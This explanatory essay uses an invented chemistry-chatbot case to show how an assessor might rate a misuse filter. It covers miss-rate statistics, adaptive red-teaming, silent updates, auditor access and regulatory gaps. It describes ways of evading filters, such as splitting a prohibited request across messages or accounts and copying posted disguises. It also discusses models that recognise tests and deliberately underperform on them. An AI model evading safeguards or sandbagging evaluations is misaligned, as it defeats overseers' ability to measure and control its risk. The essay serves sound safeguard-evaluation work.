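An assessor can rate an AI safeguard with rules that auditors and safety engineers already use for other controls, but no standard-setter has adopted a procedure for doing so. The invented case below combines such rules, and its grades and limits are illustrative, not official requirements. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes similar rules for deciding whether an AI system may operate, but acknowledges that nobody has validated them in practice.

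Suppose a developer runs a chatbot whose answers on chemistry could help someone make a weapon. A separate program, the filter, checks every request and every answer and blocks those on prohibited topics. The developer wants the filter to miss fewer than 1% of prohibited requests. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the chatbot never refuses a request, so the filter is the only safeguard.

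### The objective and the design

The UK AI Security Institute begins its five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse by having developers state what the safeguards must achieve. "Misses fewer than 1% of prohibited requests" is too vague, because it doesn't say which requests count or what a miss is. Before any testing, the assessor and the developer agree on three points:

- A prohibited request asks for help with a topic on a written list.
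- A miss is a prohibited request that gets a useful answer.
- The 1% limit applies separately to plain requests and to requests that somebody has disguised to get past the filter.

They also need a scale for "useful". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) grades answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The assessor could count 0.5 or more as useful. The developer should also limit how many ordinary chemistry questions the filter may block, since a filter could avoid all misses by blocking everything.

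To rate the design, the assessor asks what could go wrong. The original filter reads each message separately, so a user could split a prohibited request into five harmless-looking questions, much as the clerk split an invoice. The developer fixes this by having the filter read the whole conversation, but a user could still spread the questions over several accounts.

The assessor then follows one request from the chat window to the model and back, and asks the engineers whether any customers reach the model by another route. Under Srivastava's rules, a control passes a design review only if it works independently of the model's judgment, the model does not control any way around it, and it fails safely. For example, if the filter crashes, the chatbot should stop answering until the filter is running again. If the filter meets these conditions, the assessor gives the design 4 out of 5, taking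 a point off for the gap between accounts.

### Listing and checking the evidence

The assessor records where each piece of evidence came from and which version of the model it concerns. In an adaptive attempt, the tester changes the wording in response to what the filter blocks.

| Method | Source | Model version | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement that the filter meets its target | Developer's head of safety | Not stated | November 2 | No figures |
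| 300 fixed, undisguised prompts | Developer's own testers | 1 | September 7 | No misses (95% upper limit about 1.0%) |
| 50 adaptive attempts | Outside team paid by the developer | 1 | September 21 to 25 | 2 misses (95% upper limit about 12%) |
| Release log | Developer | 2 replaces 1 | October 12 | Both tests came before the update |

The sampling formula requires 299 clean tests to show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and the developer ran 300. If the assessor rereads the answers and counts even one as useful, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 1.6%, which is above the 1% target.

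Such disputes are likely. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that people often have to evaluate AI systems without a fixed standard of what is correct. An auditor can usually establish whether a company owed $14,000, but two chemists may disagree about whether a vague answer would help someone make a weapon. The assessor could have both chemists grade the answers separately, then report how often they disagree.

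The 300 prompts are weak evidence about disguised requests, because a filter could block every plain question and still miss a simply disguised one. The developer may also have trained the filter on the same prompts. The assessor can check by comparing the prompts with the training records or by testing the filter on new prompts.

The outside team's two misses in 50 attempts suggest a miss rate of 4%, but they don't prove that the filter fails its target. A filter with a miss rate of exactly 1% would let through two or more of 50 attempts about 9% of the time. Srivastava treats a claim about a rate as supported only if the upper limit is no higher than a threshold set before the test. Otherwise the claim is usually unresolved, as it would be here.

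The combined miss rate for the tests, two in 350 or 0.6%, depends mostly on how many easy prompts the developer included. Adding 650 plain prompts with no more misses would lower it to 0.2%, although disguised requests would get through as often as before.

### Rating three sets of evidence

The assessor grades the strength of the evidence from 1 to 5, regardless of whether it shows that the filter works or fails.

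| Grade | Best evidence about the version in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | A statement without any test |
| 2 | Tests that nobody has verified, or tests on another version |
| 3 | Verified tests by the developer |
| 4 | Tests by an outside team, including adaptive attempts |
| 5 | The same from two teams that worked separately, with consistent results from real use |

In the first variant, the assessor has only the head of safety's statement. A developer with a poor filter might honestly make the same statement if it had never tested disguised requests, so the evidence gets a 1.

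In the second variant, the assessor has both tests of version 1 and gives the evidence a 2. Even if the filter hasn't changed, the tests don't show that it works with version 2. If version 2 is more capable, it might understand a coded request that version 1 answered with nonsense. The filter would let the request through in both cases, but version 2 would give the user a useful answer.

Even after the update, the assessor should treat the two misses as an open problem until somebody shows that the disguises no longer work. Otherwise the developer could erase a bad result by releasing a new version.

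In the third variant, an outside team tests version 2 as customers use it, from October 26 to November 13. It repeats the 300 fixed prompts and adds 300 plain prompts of its own, with no misses. Six specialists then spend 40 hours each on disguised requests. None of their 300 attempts gets a useful answer, and the two old disguises fail too. The assessor reads the records, confirms the grading and gives the evidence a 4.

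To work out the credit, suppose users send 2,000 prohibited requests a month.

| | Statement only | Tests on version 1 | Outside tests on version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Operation | Not determined | Not determined | Works under the tested conditions |
| Evidence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Credit for the filter | None | None | Miss rate of 1% |
| Dangerous answers to plan for each month | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |

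Under the no-credit rule, the assessor plans for 2,000 dangerous answers in the first two variants without claiming that the filter stops nothing. The assessor's conclusion should make this clear. On November 16, it could read as follows:

- **Statement only:** "The design is good, except that users can spread a request over several accounts. The assessor has seen no test results and does not know whether the filter works."
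- **Tests on version 1:** "The filter blocked 300 plain requests, but two of 50 disguised ones got through. Nobody has tested it with version 2, which customers now use."
- **Outside tests on version 2:** "Six specialists found no way past the filter in 240 hours. This conclusion expires on February 14, 2027, or earlier if the model or filter changes."

Most real chatbots refuse some requests even without a filter, so an assessor would have to find out how much the filter adds. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors switch such filters on and off even in a limited audit. In an invented example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures cause harm with a control switched off, and 1 of 80 with it on. Based on the raw figures, the control appears to prevent 96% of the harm. But if the assessor compares the upper confidence limit on the harm rate with the control on to the lower limit with it off,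 the data support a reduction of only 59%.

### Attackers choose their own inputs

A random sample of payments can give a fair picture of the year because most suppliers don't know or care which checks the manager skips. Attackers look for gaps and reuse the ones they find. Suppose 0.5% of all wordings get past the filter, and somebody posts one of them online. If 40% of next month's prohibited requests copy it, the filter misses

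(0.4 × 100%) + (0.6 × 0.5%) = 40.3%.

The filter is the same as before, and a random sample of wordings would still show a miss rate of 0.5%.

An assessor can instead measure how much work it takes to get past the filter. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could do this. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained over time. Account bans count as extra time. If a tester would have lost three accounts and it takes five hours to open a new one, the developer adds 15 hours. Experts then compare the total with the time an attacker would save. If it takes 200 hours to get answers that save 50 hours of research, most attackers have little reason to use the chatbot.

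The comparison is useful only if the testers are at least as capable and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000, so their result would not apply to a state laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker may try much harder. It also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may overlook the same weaknesses again when testing.

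The 1% limit is valid only if the six specialists' 300 attempts were independent, but each specialist learned from earlier failures. If the assessor instead counts each specialist's 40 hours as one trial, six trials with no successes give a 95% upper limit of 39%. So the test can't rule out that more than a third of similar specialists would get through within 40 hours. Credit for a 1% miss rate is therefore reasonable for ordinary traffic, but not for a determined expert. The assessor should report both limits.

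Testing also has to continue after release. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, testers watch social media and black markets for new methods, and the developer has a month to respond before the estimated risk reaches its limit.

### Updates make tests out of date

Companies may keep the same payment rule for years, but AI developers often replace their models within months. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tracked "deepseek-chat", the name customers used to reach a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Over 19 months, the name referred to ten documented releases, or about one every two months. If an outside test takes 40 days and a new version arrives every 60, the results describe the version in use for only 20 of every 60 days.

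The developer can also change the filter, the chatbot's hidden instructions or the system that directs requests to different models. Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" if it affects what users see and the developer doesn't disclose it. Customers may then not know that the published tests are out of date.

A rating should have an expiry date and also list the changes that would end it early. According to *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), evidence about AI systems often loses its value suddenly, for instance when a model changes.

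*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends renewing only the evidence that each update affects. In the invented case, the list of prohibited topics, the grading scale and the 300 prompts are still usable. The developer could run the prompts on the new version before releasing it, and bring back the specialists only for larger changes.

Srivastava suggests deciding in advance how much each piece of evidence depends on each part of the system:

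| Change to the model | Evidence depends critically on the model | Evidence depends only slightly on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person reviews the evidence | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | No effect |
| Major | The evidence is no longer valid | A person reviews the evidence |

These defaults are illustrative. Many patches can add up to a major change, and Srivastava leaves it to each organisation to set a limit on the total. For example, the assessor could require a full retest after five patches.

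### A model may recognise a test

A payment manager may take more care while an auditor is watching. Similarly, a chatbot that recognises a test might give a vague answer, but give a real user a full one. The graders would then find no useful answers, and the filter would look more effective than it is.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical safety case includes the claim that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. They say the developer has to establish this, and they don't measure how often it is false. Reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case found a similar gap, since Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly on its tests.

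The assessor can write each of 300 requests in two forms, one that looks like an exam question and one that looks like a message from an ordinary customer. Suppose the chatbot gives no useful answers to the exam form and nine to the customer form. If the form made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the customer form is 1 in 512. The assessor should then use the 3% miss rate from the customer form and discard the 0% rate from the exam form.

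Equal results are less informative, because a capable model might recognise both forms as tests. It is better to test the filter by feeding it dangerous answers that the testers have written in advance. The chatbot then can't affect the result, although the test covers only the filter's check on answers.

The developer may recognise a test too, and could watch the testers' accounts more closely than others. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments where the developer can't observe or influence the work. The outside team could also use ordinary customer accounts, if its contract allows this.

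### The feared event may be too rare to observe

The developer wants to prevent a chemical attack, but the tests measure only how often the filter misses a request. Suppose it misses 20 requests a month and one in 100,000 of the resulting answers leads to an attack. There would then be one attack about every 417 years. If the answers were ten times as likely to lead to an attack, there would be one about every 42 years. The chance of a year without an attack is 99.8% in the first case and 97.6% in the second, so a year without an attack is almost no evidence of which case is true.

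Srivastava divides expected harm into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the severity of that harm. Each needs its own evidence. In the invented case, the assessor has good evidence only about whether a dangerous answer gets past the filter.

For the rest, Clymer and colleagues propose a model of how much the chatbot increases the risk. Experts estimate how long it would take a novice to cause harm with and without the chatbot, and how much time novices would be willing to spend. This makes the assumptions visible, but the result still depends on the experts' judgment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that researchers can measure how hard safeguards are to get past, but need more research to relate this to the overall risk.

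The assessor should therefore limit the conclusion to the miss rate and not claim that the filter makes attacks unlikely. The assessor can also have the developer rehearse a severe case, such as one where somebody posts a working disguise on a Friday night and 500 people copy it before Monday. The exercise would show whether staff notice and can switch off chemistry answers in time. Srivastava requires at least one such scenario for each high-consequence harm, even if the expected loss is small.

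### Outsiders may not have enough access

The outside team in the third variant has to know that it is testing the model customers use. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public information from nine AI developers. All nine had dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a customer was the one in the safety report. For example, OpenAI used general names for the models it tested in its GPT-5 safety report, while customers could choose a version dated August 7, 2025. OpenAI didn't say in the report whether this was a version it had tested.

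One person scored the nine developers, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, so some developers may show auditors more in private.

The terms of service can be another obstacle. Six of the nine developers banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use in ways that might cover it, so an assessor would need written permission for the tests. The rating should also name the service, since different sellers may add different safeguards to the same model. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have.

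To identify the model, the assessor can ask the developer for a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The hosting company Replicate already identifies its models this way, so the method is practical. If the developer refuses, the assessor can send the same questions to the test model and the public one and compare the answers. This may reveal a substitution but could miss small differences.

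Access also depends on staying on good terms with the developer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November 2026, an expert panel recommended that California consider having state officials assign auditors. Until then, the assessor can at least disclose who chose and paid the testers, and whether the developer could block publication.

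If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, that is, to treat the refusal as a sign of a problem. This goes further than giving the filter no credit. When the developer may be protecting a genuine trade secret, it is fairer to record "operation not determined, access refused". The filter still gets no credit, but the assessor doesn't accuse the developer of hiding a failure.

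### Would the no-credit rule block new safeguards?

A critic could object that a new safeguard never has much evidence behind it. If it earns no credit until experts have attacked it for weeks, developers may prefer older safeguards that are easier to document. Outside tests may also be too expensive for a small developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

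A developer can switch on a filter that has earned no credit, but can't use it as a reason to release a more dangerous model or remove another safeguard. Running the filter alongside the existing safeguards would also produce evidence about how it performs in real use.

The objection is stronger when the developer has no other safeguard and customers would benefit from the chatbot. The assessor could then give a provisional rating with an expiry date, such as "design 4, operation not determined, evidence 2, valid for 30 days". During those 30 days, the developer could offer the chatbot only to customers whose identity it has checked. If these customers sent ten prohibited requests and the filter blocked none of them, the chatbot would give ten dangerous answers instead of 2,000.

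Ten may still be too many if a single answer could help someone kill thousands of people. Srivastava therefore doesn't accept having fewer users as enough protection against severe harm. The developer also needs a control that stops the dangerous answers from reaching anyone, and evidence that it works. In this case, a chemist could approve each answer on a sensitive topic before the customer sees it.

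A provisional rating can become permanent if the assessor keeps renewing it, so it should lapse at the end of the 30 days unless the developer has supplied new test results. Somebody also has to report failures, as in the staged approval of aircraft, so the developer could reward users who report misses.

### Do grades suggest false precision?

"Evidence 4" is a judgment, not a measurement, because the assessor chose both the scale and the grade. Even the 1% limit depends on whether the attempts were independent and whether the chemists agreed about every answer. A board might conclude, without basis, that a filter that scored 4 is a third better than one that scored 3.

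The assessor can reduce this risk by reporting the two grades side by side, with the finding on operation and the test counts. A reader who sees "design 4; evidence 2; 2 misses in 50 disguised requests on the previous version" has little reason to treat the grades as exact. Srivastava also refuses to combine ratings into a single score.

The critic is right that, for a single filter, the grades add little to a clear description of the tests. They are more useful to a developer with 50 safeguards, who needs to see quickly which ones have good designs but no tests. For that purpose, words such as "strong" and "weak" would work as well as numbers, and readers would not be tempted to average them.

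A low evidence grade can also look like criticism of the filter, a mistake that *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns against.

### No agreed objectives or thresholds

Financial auditors have long-established standards for what to test. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors of the most advanced AI systems lack criteria that are both detailed enough and universally accepted, and they have no consensus on which changes should trigger a new assessment. A critic could therefore say that the filter's assessor is only measuring the developer against a target the developer chose.

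Governments have not filled this gap. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors to check whether AI controls work as intended. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test. California passed two laws on AI auditors the same month, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws regulate who may carry out audits and don't require developers to be audited. The panel that reported in November recommended state safety standards, which legislators have yet to adopt.

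An assessor can still test against a developer's own target if the developer publishes it beforehand and can't change it after seeing the results. But the developer could choose an easy target. With a limit of 5% instead of 1%, it could get the same rating with only 59 clean tests, a fifth of the work, even though five times as many dangerous answers could reach users.

The assessor should print the target beside the rating and explain what meeting the target would mean in practice. Letting through twenty harmful answers a month may be acceptable if they are crude insults, but not if they are usable instructions for a chemical weapon. Testers can show whether the filter meets the target, but someone else has to decide how many such answers the public should tolerate.
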